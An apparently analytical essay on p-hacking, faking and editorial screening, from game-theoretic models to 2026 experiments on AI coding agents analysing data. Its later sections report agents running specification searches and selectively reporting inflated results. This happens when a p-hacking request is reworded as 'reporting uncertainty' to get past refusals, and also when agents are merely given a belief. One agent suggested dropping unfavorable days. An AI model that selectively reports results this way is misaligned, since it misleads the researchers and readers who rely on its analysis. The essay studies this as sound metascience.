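In McCloskey and Michaillat's model, researchers respond to a stricter threshold only by searching longer. In Felgenhauer and Xu's model, researchers can also fake a result. The editor publishes any surprising result from an experiment that appears accurate enough, and can't tell whether the researcher ran it.

Suppose a claim has a 30% prior probability of being true, and publication is worth 1 to the researcher whether or not the claim is true. The researcher can run one experiment, which lowers the payoff by 0.1, or fake a result, which lowers it by 0.75 because of the risk of punishment. If the editor requires an experiment that is right 80% of the time, an honest attempt gets published with probability 0.38 and has an expected payoff of 0.28. Faking has an expected payoff of 0.25, so the researcher stays honest. If the editor requires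 95% accuracy, false positives become less likely and the expected payoff of an honest attempt falls to 0.22. The researcher then fakes the result, so the claim is certain to be published but is true only 30% of the time.

A stricter standard can also discourage faking. A researcher who values publication only if the claim is true gains from more accurate experiments. If the downside of faking is 0.15 for this researcher, faking has a net value of 0.15. An honest experiment is worth 0.14 at 80% accuracy and 0.185 at 95%, so the researcher would fake under the 80% standard but run the honest experiment under the 95% standard.

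Felgenhauer and Xu conclude that editors should not hold methods that are easy to fake to a higher standard than those that are hard to fake. They warn that a 2018 proposal by 72 researchers to lower the usual p-value threshold for new discoveries could lead to more published fakes. Their model shows how this could happen but doesn't estimate how many researchers would change their behavior.

Limiting the number of attempts carries a similar risk, because it can make faking a result more attractive. Felgenhauer (2021), in *Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration*, compares unlimited private experiments with a rule that researchers must register a single experiment in advance. In one example, the claim has an even chance of being true and each experiment is right 80% of the time. Without the rule, the researcher gives up after four failures and doesn't fake a result, because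 the claim is by then very probably false. With the rule, the researcher must stop after one failure, when the claim is still plausible enough to make faking worthwhile.

If a true publication counts as 1 and a false one as −1, the registration rule lowers the average value of the researcher's work from 0.204 to zero. If the researcher would not fake a result, the value rises instead to 0.3. Registration therefore works well for fairly honest researchers but may backfire with opportunistic ones.

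### Signs of search in published results

If researchers adjust their analyses to reach statistical significance, there should be too many p-values just below 0.05. Abel Brodeur and colleagues (2016) looked for this excess in 50,000 tests from three leading economics journals. They found too few p-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and too many just below 0.05. They estimated that the excess made up 10% to 20% of the marginally significant results, and concluded that journals' preference for significance could not fully explain the pattern.

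This method detects slow p-hacking much better than fast p-hacking. In fast p-hacking, a researcher redraws until a result is significant, and that result may be well past the threshold. Cai and colleagues find a cluster just above 1.96 standard errors in nudge research but no clear cluster in aid research, where they estimate that p-hacking did more harm. They cite Hristos Doucouliagos and Martin Paldam, who argue that aid researchers choose control variables to get positive, significant estimates. If changing the controls moves an estimate a long way, choosing them this way would act like fast p-hacking and leave little sign near the threshold.

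### Seventy-one teams and one question

Published results rarely show what else a researcher could have reported. In an experiment published in 2022, Nate Breznau, Eike Mark Rinke and Alexander Wuttke gave 71 teams, 158 researchers in all, the same survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social programs. Before the analysis, the researchers said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams estimated 1,253 statistical models, and the results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

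Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke concluded that the researchers' characteristics did not explain the differences. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the data and concluded the opposite. Of the models from the nine anti-immigration teams, 11.9% showed a significant negative effect and 3.7% a significant positive one. For the 31 pro-immigration teams, the figures were 2.8% and 5.9%. After controls for team size, experience and academic discipline, the average gap between the two groups was equivalent to moving from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all estimates.

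The original analysis compared teams with different views while holding many features of their models constant. Borjas and Breznau object that this removes the effect they are looking for, because views may influence results through the choice of model. They find that combinations of five choices, such as which countries to include and whether to measure immigration as a stock or a flow, account for about two-thirds of the gap between those teams' results.

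That objection is sound, but the finding is in dispute. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced the numbers but argued that a coding error had effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. When they restored these estimates, the link between views and results was no longer significant. The link also disappeared when they used the outcome variable and weights from the earlier study. In their reply, *A lack of robustness in robustness checking*, Borjas and Breznau deny that there was a coding error and see no reason to change their conclusions.

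Even without the disputed estimates, the evidence was limited. The raw average estimates differed little between the groups, and the gap became large only after controls for academic discipline were added. Borjas and Breznau tried 883 versions of their own analysis and found an effect significant at the 10% level in 88% of them. But these versions all use the same 71 teams, and their agreement can't rule out an error in a coding decision they share. The experiment clearly shows that competent researchers can get very different answers from the same data, but it does not reliably show that those answers varied with the researchers' politics.

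### Disagreement without selection

Analysts of the same data can disagree even if none of them chose a model for its result. A sociologist and an economist may use different models because they trained differently, and each might have kept the same model whatever the result. Borjas and Breznau's data don't record which analyses the teams tried and discarded, so even a firm link between the teams' views and their estimates would not prove that they had searched for results they liked.

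Honest disagreement about which model to use still makes a result less certain. Suppose a claim is false, random error has a standard deviation of 1, and the choice of model adds an error with the same standard deviation. An analyst who picks a model without looking at the results, and calculates the standard error as if that model were known to be right, gets a significant favorable result 8% of the time, instead of the 2.5% expected from random error alone. If the analyst runs five models and reports the highest estimate, this happens 25% of the time.

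If many analysts chose their models without seeing the results, some estimates would be too high and others too low, and these errors would partly cancel in an average unless the models were all biased the same way. Choosing which analysis to report by its result pushes each analyst's error toward the result they want, so averaging reports from analysts who want the same result doesn't remove this bias.

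Borjas and Breznau suggest a mechanism somewhere between the two. Research takes effort, so an analyst may stop looking once the data seem to support an appealing story, and continue if they don't. The analyst may never consciously prefer one result to another, yet still checks unwelcome results more than welcome ones. This is optional stopping applied to the search for a model, and it biases the report even if every analysis was defensible.

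## What do the models predict when another trial costs almost nothing?

When trials are nearly free, the models predict that a sender may do as well as one who commits in advance or may be unable to persuade anyone, depending on what the receiver can see and how much evidence they can demand. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run analysis code, have made this a practical question in fields that work with existing data. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, used such agents regularly.

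The table shows what happens in the running example as the cost of a trial approaches zero. For experiments the sender designs, it shows the sender's best equilibrium.

| What the receiver sees | Chance of acceptance | Chance of a correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| Every trial, each one tiny | 60% | 70% |
| Every trial, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.8 | 47.5% | 82.5% |
| Only successes, and demands a fixed number | 0% | 70% |
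| Only successes, and demands more as trials get cheaper | 30% | 100% |
| One success from an experiment the sender designed, if each attempt costs a little | 30% | 100% |
| One success from an experiment the sender designed, if attempts are free up to a large limit that only the sender knows | 60% | 70% |
| The highest of a known number of scores, normal noise | 30% | 100% |
| The highest of a known number of scores, exponential noise | 31.4% | 77.1% |

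The first two rows assume that the receiver accepts as soon as the belief reaches 0.5. Henry and Ottaviani's receiver can insist on more evidence and would wait to learn the truth if research were free. With normal noise, the receiver approaches certainty only slowly.

### Cheaper trials don't make proof cheaper

A receiver who sees only successes has to demand more of them as the cost of a trial falls. If the sender knows whether the claim is true, the required number must lie between αV/c and βV/c, as before. When a trial costs 0.01% of V, that is between 2,000 and 8,000 successes, a hundred times as many as when it costs 1%. A sender who doesn't know at first is soon in the same position, because they learn the truth from the first few dozen trials, which make up a tiny fraction of the total cost.

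The honest sender saves almost nothing from cheaper trials. The lowest standard that deters a sender with a false claim is just above αV/c successes, and each success takes 1/β trials on average if the claim is true. The honest sender therefore spends at least:

(αV/c) × (1/β) × c = αV/β

In the running example, the honest sender pays about V/4 in total however cheap each trial is, because the standard works only if it makes a false claim too expensive to support. But when trials become a hundred times cheaper, the receiver has to read a hundred times as many results.

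If the sender can show only a limited number of results, the receiver eventually can't raise the standard further. When the limit is 50 successes, persuasion fails once a trial costs V/250 or less.

### One result that looks almost conclusive

A sender who can design the experiment may still persuade with a single result, but only if the result, taken at face value, would support a much higher belief than the sender needs to establish. In Arieli and Stewart's product example, establishing a belief of 0.75 takes a result with a face value of 0.955 if the seller can run ten free tests on average, and 0.995 if the seller can run a hundred.

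A receiver who knows the design of a test also needs to know whether repeating it cost the sender anything, because the same report can mean very different things depending on what stopped the search. Suppose the prior probability that a claim is true is 0.3, and the test never misses a true claim and favors a false one 1% of the time. If each attempt costs 0.01V, as in the prosecutor's hidden investigation, a favorable result can be taken at face value and raises that probability to 0.977. If attempts are free and the sender can run 74 on average, the same result raises it only to 0.5.

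### From 50 checks to 7,000

In a 2026 working paper, Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres ask what a journal should demand when analyses take few resources. The blogger dyb summarizes the paper's proofs and estimates in a post named after it, *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*.

In the model, the journal announces in advance how it will respond to any set of reported results. The researcher doesn't know at first whether the effect is absent, moderate or very large. They pay for each analysis, see its p-value and decide whether to run another. They then report whichever results give the best chance of acceptance, and the journal can't tell what they left out.

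Fishman and Sekeres prove that the journal loses its ability to tell good papers from bad ones if the number of reported results doesn't grow as fast as the number of trials the researcher can afford to run. This holds even for a researcher with no wish to mislead, since a short report from a diligent researcher looks the same as one from a p-hacker. The journal can solve the problem by requiring a number of significant results proportional to 1/c, and no other rule can do better by more than a constant factor.

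In *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*, Sekeres works through a simpler version with independent analyses that are each either favorable or unfavorable. The journal eventually learns the truth if it requires favorable results from a fixed share, between α and β, of the analyses the researcher can run. For the running example, the table compares requiring a fixed number of favorable results with requiring a share of one half.

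| Trials the sender can run | Posterior after three successes | Posterior if at least half are successes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.571 | 0.928 |
| 20 | 0.351 | 0.994 |
| 40 | 0.302 | Above 0.999 |

To estimate how much less time an analysis now takes, Fishman and Sekeres compared an agent with human researchers. According to dyb, the agent reproduced a paper's baseline results in 14 minutes, about 172 times faster than the fastest human reanalysis in a study of 41 papers, which took 40 hours. They also had agents run 5,793 analyses from about 100 economics papers to see how strong such results usually are and how closely they agree.

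The papers themselves had reported a median of 50 regressions. Taking 50 significant checks as the old requirement, Fishman and Sekeres calculate that a journal would now need about 7,000 to keep false claims to 5% of the papers it accepts. The requirement rises 140-fold, nearly as fast as the cost falls. They use the number to argue that journals should stop counting checks chosen by the author and instead examine a set of analyses fixed before anyone has seen the results. They don't intend the 7,000-check requirement as a policy.

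The cost estimate is the weakest part of the calculation. It comes from a single timed run, and dyb thinks the cost has probably fallen further, because the average human reanalysis took 13 days. But the cost in the model is that of one more analysis, and most of those 40 hours presumably went on understanding the paper and setting up the code. A researcher who has already done that can add a control variable in a few minutes without an agent. The cost of one more analysis may therefore have fallen by much less than a factor of 172.

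### Why not just lower the p-value?

Fishman and Sekeres also prove that a journal does better to require a larger number of significant checks than to require a lower p-value on each. If the journal lowers the p-value threshold, the researcher searches for longer and still shows the journal only a few results.

This seems to contradict McCloskey and Michaillat, whose stricter threshold keeps the false-positive rate at 5% even after researchers adjust to it. In their model, the search ends at an unpredictable deadline. If agents make each test so quick that the researcher's chance of finishing it in time rises from 80% to 99%, the threshold has to fall from 1.04% to 0.05%. If the claim has a prior probability of 0.3 and one test has a power of 0.8 at the usual threshold, a significant result still raises the claim's probability to 0.89.

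The two models differ in how much a single test can reveal. McCloskey and Michaillat's test statistic has no upper limit, so one extreme value can be strong evidence. Fishman and Sekeres assume a limit on the information in each test. The running example has such a limit because each trial either succeeds or fails, and no threshold gives one success a likelihood ratio above 4.

For observational data, it is safer to assume a limit. A tiny p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a biased analysis, and an agent that tries many models may find one whose bias produces a huge effect. dyb points out that Fishman and Sekeres's calibration treats very large effects as true, although this kind of search could produce some of them.

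### When reviewing stays expensive

A referee who spends a minute on each check could read 50 in less than an hour, but 7,000 would take almost three working weeks. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models what happens when research gets easier to produce but not to review. Researchers know how good their projects are, while the editor sees only each paper's scope (how extensive and ambitious it is) and uses it to decide how thoroughly reviewers should examine the paper.

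Suppose a thorough review is worth 10 to any researcher, and each extra experiment costs a weak researcher 1 and a strong researcher 0.5. If an editor reserves thorough reviews for papers with 11 extra experiments, only strong researchers will submit such papers. If AI cuts both costs to a tenth, the editor must require more than 100 extra experiments to keep weak researchers from imitating strong ones.

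Reviewers have to check this extra work. Achim proves that any fixed amount of reviewer time eventually becomes too little to hold the incentive to imitate at a fixed level while still establishing something of value. The editor then has to treat weak and strong papers more alike, so reviewers spend more of their time on weak papers. They volunteer time in proportion to what they expect to contribute, so they offer less. Past some point, the amount of verified knowledge stops rising and may fall, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. If the editor could see quality directly, cheaper production would never reduce the amount of verified knowledge.

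The editor in Achim's model faces much the same problem as the journal in Fishman and Sekeres's model, even though nobody in Achim's model hides a result. Both rely on a signal that is informative because it is costly to imitate, and both need more of it as it gets cheaper.

The evidence for the bottleneck is limited. Achim reports that submissions to Elsevier's journals rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025. In data from a large submission system, the share of review invitations that researchers accepted fell from 43% in 2018 to 22% in 2024. But the number of invitations more than doubled over those years, so the number accepted did not fall. These figures are stronger evidence that the workload grew than that reviewers withdrew. The invitation data also end before coding agents came into wide use in 2025.

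Achim has better evidence that sophisticated writing has lost its value as a signal. In a study by Kusumegi and colleagues, more sophisticated writing was associated with a higher chance of publication for manuscripts written by people, but a lower chance for those written with the help of a language model.

Achim proposes, among other remedies, a submission fee that depends on a paper's scope. In an example with two kinds of researcher, this fee can fully solve the editor's information problem if production costs are low enough. It restores the cost that AI has removed, without giving reviewers more to read. It would be less useful against hidden trials, because a journal can't charge for analyses it doesn't know about.

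Achim doesn't conclude that cheaper research makes society worse off, because the savings may outweigh any loss of verified knowledge.

### One dataset can't replace thousands of trials

The prediction that 7,000 checks would restore a journal's standards depends on treating most of them as separate pieces of evidence. Fishman and Sekeres allow for some overlap by placing each paper's analyses in a sequence, estimating a correlation of 0.151 between neighbors, and letting it fade with distance. The effective number of independent analyses is then about 85% of the actual number.

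That is hard to accept for a single dataset. If chance has made the treated patients in a sample unusually healthy, that imbalance affects the seven-thousandth analysis as much as the first. dyb also reports that about 65% of the variation in the test statistics was between papers. Some of that reflects differences in the true effects, but some may be luck shared by all the analyses of one dataset, and the correlation between neighbors could easily miss it.

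Suppose instead that a journal sees an unlimited number of analyses, and that every pair has the same correlation. It accepts the claim if at least half of the analyses are significant at the 5% level in the claimed direction. The last column assumes that the prior is 0.3 and each analysis has a power of 0.8.

| Correlation between analyses | Chance that a false claim passes | Posterior after passing |
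|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 4.1% | 0.89 |
| 1 (the same as a single analysis) | 5.0% | 0.87 |

When checks have a correlation of 0.9, an endless table of them is barely more informative than one analysis planned in advance. Correlation also limits how much a sender can gain by searching for a lucky result. Easy analysis of one dataset is therefore less dangerous than easily run trials would be, but it is also much less useful as proof. Fa and Culjak (2026) argue similarly in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that further analysis can't replace an experiment designed to distinguish between competing explanations.

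### Does the search ever run out?

Trials that cost nothing are harmless if there are few reasonable analyses and the receiver sets a demanding standard. Suppose there are only ten reasonable analyses, each independent and as accurate as a trial in the running example, and a journal requires eight favorable results. If a researcher tries all ten, a false claim passes only 0.008% of the time, while a true claim passes 68% of the time. Sekeres uses this kind of limit to show that a fixed standard can be useful, but warns that the standard may fail if the number of reasonable analyses grows as testing gets cheaper.

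AI agents make such growth likely. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) points out that a conventional search covers options fixed in advance, such as a list of control variables, whereas an agent can rewrite the code itself. It therefore proposes limiting where and how much the agent may search, recording what the agent tried, and running a final test on data the agent didn't use.

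A researcher can also switch hypotheses. If they test 10,000 false ones against the standard above, they have a 54% chance of finding at least one that passes. The journal could inspect all ten analyses of that hypothesis and still miss the problem, because it wouldn't see the other 9,999 hypotheses the researcher tried. Sekeres concludes that no amount of checking one hypothesis can make up for an unlimited search across hypotheses.

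### Which trials have become cheap

AI has reduced the cost of analysis much more than the cost of collecting data. *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research, Adjudication and Attention Will Become the Bottlenecks* lists data cleaning, routine coding and standard statistical methods among the tasks that are now very inexpensive, but not fieldwork or access to hard-to-collect data. A company still has to recruit and treat patients for every drug trial, including any failed trial it hides. The earlier results for costly experiments therefore remain the better guide to such trials, although the company can now analyze each trial in many more ways.

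Experiments on AI agents are an exception and come closest to the models' assumption of cheap new trials, because a researcher can produce new data by running the agent again. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) warns that the low cost of trying another configuration can make specification search routine and largely invisible. However, repeated runs of one AI system can share its peculiarities, so they may reveal little about how other systems behave.

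### What receivers do about it

The low-cost predictions also depend on receivers knowing how little trials cost. If a receiver takes one success at face value and trials are free, the sender can get every claim accepted. The receiver is then right 30% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who refuses every claim.

A receiver who corrects for selection will still correct too little if their estimate of how many trials the sender can run is out of date. Suppose a receiver thinks the sender can run five trials and therefore demands two successes. If the sender can now run hundreds, almost every false claim will meet this standard. In Farina and colleagues' laboratory games, receivers corrected too little even when they knew how many results the sender had to choose from. A reader who doesn't know that number will probably find it even harder to correct enough.

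Receivers, such as journals, can use agents too. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) used AI agents to test the robustness of ten published management studies for $28 to $96 per paper. The median was $56 and a little over three hours of agent time. These were favorable cases, since each study came with data and code that reproduced its main estimate.

If agents cut the effort of reading a check by a factor of 172 as well, reading 7,000 checks would take about as much effort as reading 41 used to. In Achim's model, better verification tools likewise increase both the knowledge that reviewers can verify and the time they are willing to give.

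Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026) reports that several of the top five economics journals are experimenting with Refine, an AI tool that looks for errors in papers. Ben Golub, who helped create Refine, says it finds problems in at least a third of papers that have already been through referees at top journals. This figure comes from one of the tool's developers, and it doesn't show how many of the problems would have changed a paper's conclusion.

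AI can run many versions of an analysis quickly, but the results can still be hard to interpret. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, Jessica Hullman (2026) asked the coding agent Claude Code to reproduce one of Hullman's own studies and vary the analysis. The agent worked much faster than a person could have, but it summarized the variants by the share that were statistically significant. Hullman objects that this share has no clear meaning, because the variants are not a random sample of any population of analyses.

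Hullman also expects authors to run automated checks throughout their research, and reports that computer scientists already feel it is risky to submit a paper that still raises many objections from an AI reviewer. These checks will remove some real errors. But if authors can run a journal's checks in private and revise until the paper passes, each run becomes another hidden trial.

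## Do AI agents search for favorable results when they analyse data?

AI agents usually don't search for favorable results when the user asks a plain question, but certain wordings of the request often lead them to do so. In one experiment, agents also leaned toward an opinion that the prompt had given them, even though nobody asked them to support it. There is almost no evidence on whether agents select results to serve their own aims.

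### A blunt request and a polite one

*Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. Eight prompts combined two ways of describing the research with four levels of pressure to find an effect. Each agent received each prompt ten times for each study, for a total of 640 sessions.

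According to the summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), both agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts. When a prompt openly asked for significant results, the agents refused and treated the request as scientific misconduct. But when a prompt described the request as a way of reporting uncertainty, they searched systematically through specifications and produced inflated estimates. The inflation was greater when the study's design left more choices to the analyst.

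The reworded request is hard to refuse because a researcher could make it honestly. Running many specifications and publishing the whole range of estimates is a way of being open about uncertainty. It is p-hacking if the researcher publishes only the highest estimate, and the agent can't determine which the user will do. Gunsilius and colleagues write more generally that an agent's own caution about p-hacking is useful but gives no statistical guarantee.

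### Requests from real users

Employees at Meta have made similar requests at work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps the company's staff with A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on randomly chosen groups of users. A language model chooses which procedures to run, but ordinary code computes every number in the tables and figures in its reports. This prevents the model from inventing those numbers, but it doesn't prevent selection.

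One experimenter asked the agent whether any seven-day period had a significant result. Another said that the result would be significant without a certain date and asked for valid reasons to remove that date. Such prompts occasionally worked. In some sessions, the agent itself recommended removing days with unfavorable readings.

These requests can greatly increase the risk of a false positive. Suppose a change to a product has no effect, the test lasts 28 days, and the daily results are independent and equally noisy. The chance that at least one of the four separate weeks gives a false positive at the 5% level is 19%, and it is higher if the week can start on any day. If the experimenter instead drops the worst day and analyzes the rest as usual, the false-positive rate of a one-sided 5% test rises to about 10%.

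Daley and colleagues don't report how many sessions involved p-hacking, or how often the same employees did it before they had an agent. Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time windows, exclusions added after seeing the data, and experiments extended after seeing the results.

### Opposing beliefs and no request to search

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents a belief but did not tell them to p-hack or reach a particular result. One of their four questions was whether immigration reduces public support for social programs, which the 71 human teams had studied with the same survey data. The others were whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index.

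Miao and colleagues used Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6 to run 20 agents for each of the two opposing beliefs on each question, or 160 in all. Each agent received a short paragraph stating one side's belief, followed by an instruction to analyze the data rigorously. It worked in ten rounds, fitting ten specifications in each, and could see all its earlier results before planning the next ten. It then chose one of the 100 specifications as its reported finding. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, or less than two cents per specification.

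Agents with opposing beliefs reported different results on all four questions. On immigration, the two groups' average estimates differed by 0.020, meaning they disagreed by two percentage points about how much support for social programs changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one point. This gap was 72% of the 0.028 that Miao and colleagues calculated for the human teams. The agents differed much more than the humans in statistical significance, with average z-scores (estimates divided by their standard errors) 5.7 apart, compared with 0.6 for the human teams.

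Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with attitudes. The two groups of agents still differed by 0.008, so part of the gap came from how they handled the data.

The 72% figure is less reliable than the experiment behind it. Miao and colleagues labeled human teams "anti-immigration" if they had strongly expected immigration to reduce support for social programs, but someone can expect that without opposing immigration. Researchers also still disagree about whether the human teams' views affected their results. The finding about agents doesn't depend on the comparison with human teams, because the two groups of agents differed only in the belief stated in the prompt.

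### Exploration and selection

These agents logged every specification, including the ones they discarded, so Miao and colleagues could separate two sources of bias. They measured exploration by how much the gap between the two groups' average estimates grew from the first round to the tenth. They measured selection by how much wider the gap was in the results the agents chose to report than in the tenth-round averages.

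As a hypothetical example, if the gap is 0.001 in the first round, 0.012 in the tenth and 0.020 in the final reports, exploration accounts for 0.011 of the gap and selection for 0.008. In the real data, the gap was close to zero in the first round on every question and then grew steadily. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially.

The choice of immigration measure is an example of this exploration. Specifications that used the number of immigrants living in a country mostly gave negative estimates, while those that used the number of new arrivals tended to give positive ones. The odds of using new arrivals were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents.

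The agents also reacted differently to the same result. Two of them found nearly identical negative estimates in a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent took this as evidence that immigration reduces support. The pro-immigration agent blamed differences between countries and decided to control for them. Across the whole experiment, that control made a positive estimate less likely, so the agent had not chosen a step that was sure to produce a favorable result. But it continued its analysis after an unwelcome result, a habit that Borjas and Breznau suspected in human researchers.

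Requiring agents to report every specification they ran would expose selection, because readers could compare the result the agent chose with the other 99. It would not remove the bias that comes from exploration, which determines which specifications the agent runs.

### What reviewers could see

Most of these reports looked acceptable. An AI reviewer, Codex with GPT-5.4, read a summary of each one and found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 (86%). People with PhD-level statistical training also checked 40 of them. Three people reviewed each report, and at least two of the three passed it in 31 cases (78%). The AI reviewer passed reports from both sides at similar rates, and the gaps described above come only from reports that it passed.

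Miao and colleagues conclude that the opposing results came from sound analyses, but the reviews are weaker evidence for this than the conclusion suggests. The human reviewers often disagreed, and the AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 70% of the reports. Two reviewers who passed 86% and 78% of reports at random would also agree about 70% of the time. Miao and colleagues use a different measure, which is less sensitive to high pass rates, and describe the agreement as moderate.

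Even perfect reviewers would have missed the selection, because they saw only the specification the agent had chosen. They were like a receiver who sees one success but doesn't know how many trials there were.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a number that would tell such a receiver how unusual the reported result is. The m-value (short for multiverse value) compares a reported result, t, with a reference set of other reasonable analyses of the same data:

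m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result of t or less) and (share with a result of t or more)

If 1% of the reference analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, m is 0.02. Someone who draws 100 analyses at random from the set and reports the highest result can expect an m of roughly this size. An m-value compares the reported result with what other analyses would give on the same data, unlike a p-value, which compares it with what the same analysis might have given on other data.

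To build the reference set, Miao and colleagues use a method they call Agentic Bootstrap. They have agents with opposing and neutral starting points analyze the data many times, log every specification, and discard those that fail review. For the immigration question, 60 runs cost about $100 and produced about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 passed review. Estimates were negative in 71% of these, and the middle 95% of z-scores ran from −5.3 to 2.9. Someone who wanted a significant result in either direction could therefore have found one that passed review.

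They then calculated m-values for 897 specifications from 42 human teams. If the human results had been random draws from the reference set, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among the human teams' statistically significant results, the share was 40%, compared with 16.7% among the agents' significant results. Miao and colleagues see this as consistent with substantial selective reporting.

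A share of 13.5% would arise if each human result were the most favorable of about six draws from the reference set, but it would also arise without any selection if human results followed a bell curve about 30% wider than the agents'. The teams reported an average of 21 specifications each, so most of these results were not chosen as headline findings. About a fifth of the results used types of model that the agents never tried.

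The m-value also depends on how researchers build the reference set. If they include more agents with strong beliefs, the set's results vary more and an extreme result looks more ordinary. Changing the model had less effect. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the set with Codex, 93% of the human results stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold.

A typical result can also be wrong. If most analysts leave out the same important variable, an analyst who includes it may get a very low m-value. A low m-value is therefore a good reason to ask why the researcher chose that analysis, but not a sufficient reason to reject the result.

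### When the estimates stay put and the verdict moves

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the same immigration question to newer models and got a different result. They ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each per prompt. One prompt told the agent it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and wanted tougher immigration laws. This prompt barely changed either agent's average estimate, which went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations.

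Another prompt told the agent to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis that immigration reduces support.

| | Claude Code: neutral prompt, selective prompt | Codex: neutral prompt, selective prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates that were significantly negative | 18.7%, 26.0% | 23.4%, 24.7% |
| Runs that declared the hypothesis supported | 10%, 90% | 15%, 25% |

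Claude Code's conclusions reversed even though its estimates changed little. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Code stated in advance what would count as support in 11 of its 20 plans, compared with 8 under the selective prompt.

Their figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation. Claude Code declared support in none of the 11 neutral runs with a rule but in at least six of the eight selective runs with one, so it must also have chosen easier rules or applied them more loosely in the selective runs. For example, only two selective plans required a minimum number of outcomes to be significant, compared with six neutral plans.

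A reader who has all the estimates can catch this kind of distortion, because the conclusion doesn't match them. An agent that reports only one well-chosen estimate is harder to catch, because that estimate does support the conclusion.

In their own experiment, Balani and Panda gave a model a fixed summary of results to explain, so it could not search for favorable ones. They combined four kinds of results with four instructions, ranging from neutral to extremely critical or extremely eager for good news, and collected 30 responses for each combination. Another AI model judged the 480 responses.

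The model almost never made a result look better than the data justified; the judge found only five such responses. The largest errors were in the opposite direction. When Balani and Panda told the model to be as critical as possible, it wrongly cast doubt on a genuine effect in 97% of its responses. When they asked it to look for positive signals in a study too small to settle the question, every response contained a factual error, usually treating the inconclusive result as good evidence of no effect. Pressure for good news may therefore be much more dangerous when an agent can choose which analyses to run than when it only describes a result.

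### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because their prompts differed. Asher and colleagues' agents refused a blunt request for significant results, while Alizadeh and colleagues' Claude Code followed a request to select supportive results from "alternative analytically defensible approaches". That wording sounds like ordinary research, as did the request to report uncertainty that got past the refusals of Asher and colleagues' agents.

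Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, compared several levels of pressure in the same experiment. They ran four models, two versions of Claude and two of Alibaba's Qwen, on three datasets for a total of 4,946 runs. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible in the prompt made only a modest difference. Agents encouraged to p-hack declared the hypothesis supported 34 to 66 percentage points more often than agents told it was implausible, depending on the dataset.

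An AI auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the strongest encouragement to p-hack, compared with 23% of the neutral runs, so the misconduct was partly detectable. But the runs it did not reject still leaned toward the requested conclusion.

A stated belief had a clear effect in Miao and colleagues' experiment but none on Alizadeh and colleagues' estimates. The most likely reason is that the tasks differed. Miao and colleagues made each agent look at its results and try again nine times, then pick a single finding. Their two groups, believers and opponents, barely differed in the first round, so the agents would have seemed unbiased if they had stopped there. Alizadeh and colleagues didn't require repeated rounds, and they averaged all the estimates from each run instead of looking at one chosen result. They also compared believers with neutral agents rather than opponents, which should produce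 a smaller gap.

Alizadeh and colleagues also let their agents search the web, where they could have found the published result of little effect. Freedom to choose what to measure is a less likely explanation, because Miao and colleagues found similar gaps when they fixed the outcome and the immigration measure in advance. None of these experiments varied only the number of rounds, which would be the obvious way to settle the question.

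The evidence on newer models is mixed. In a February draft, *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) asked 14 models to estimate how mergers affected hospital prices, using simulated data with a known effect. The prompts said that the user wanted to determine the effect, to show that prices rose, or to show that they didn't. Across 2,160 responses, newer models generally gave more accurate estimates with the neutral prompt but shifted them more when the user wanted to show no rise. Allen and Peterson suggest that a model that can analyze data in more ways also has more ways to produce the result the user wants.

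That would be a worrying trend, but model generation can't be the whole explanation. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are about the same age, yet the selective prompt changed one model's verdicts far more than the other's. Developers have since released newer versions of both, so these percentages may not apply to current agents.

### Hidden trials by AI developers

AI developers can also run hidden trials of their own models, as Meta did on Chatbot Arena. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing ten variants instead of one raised the developer's best score by about 100 points.

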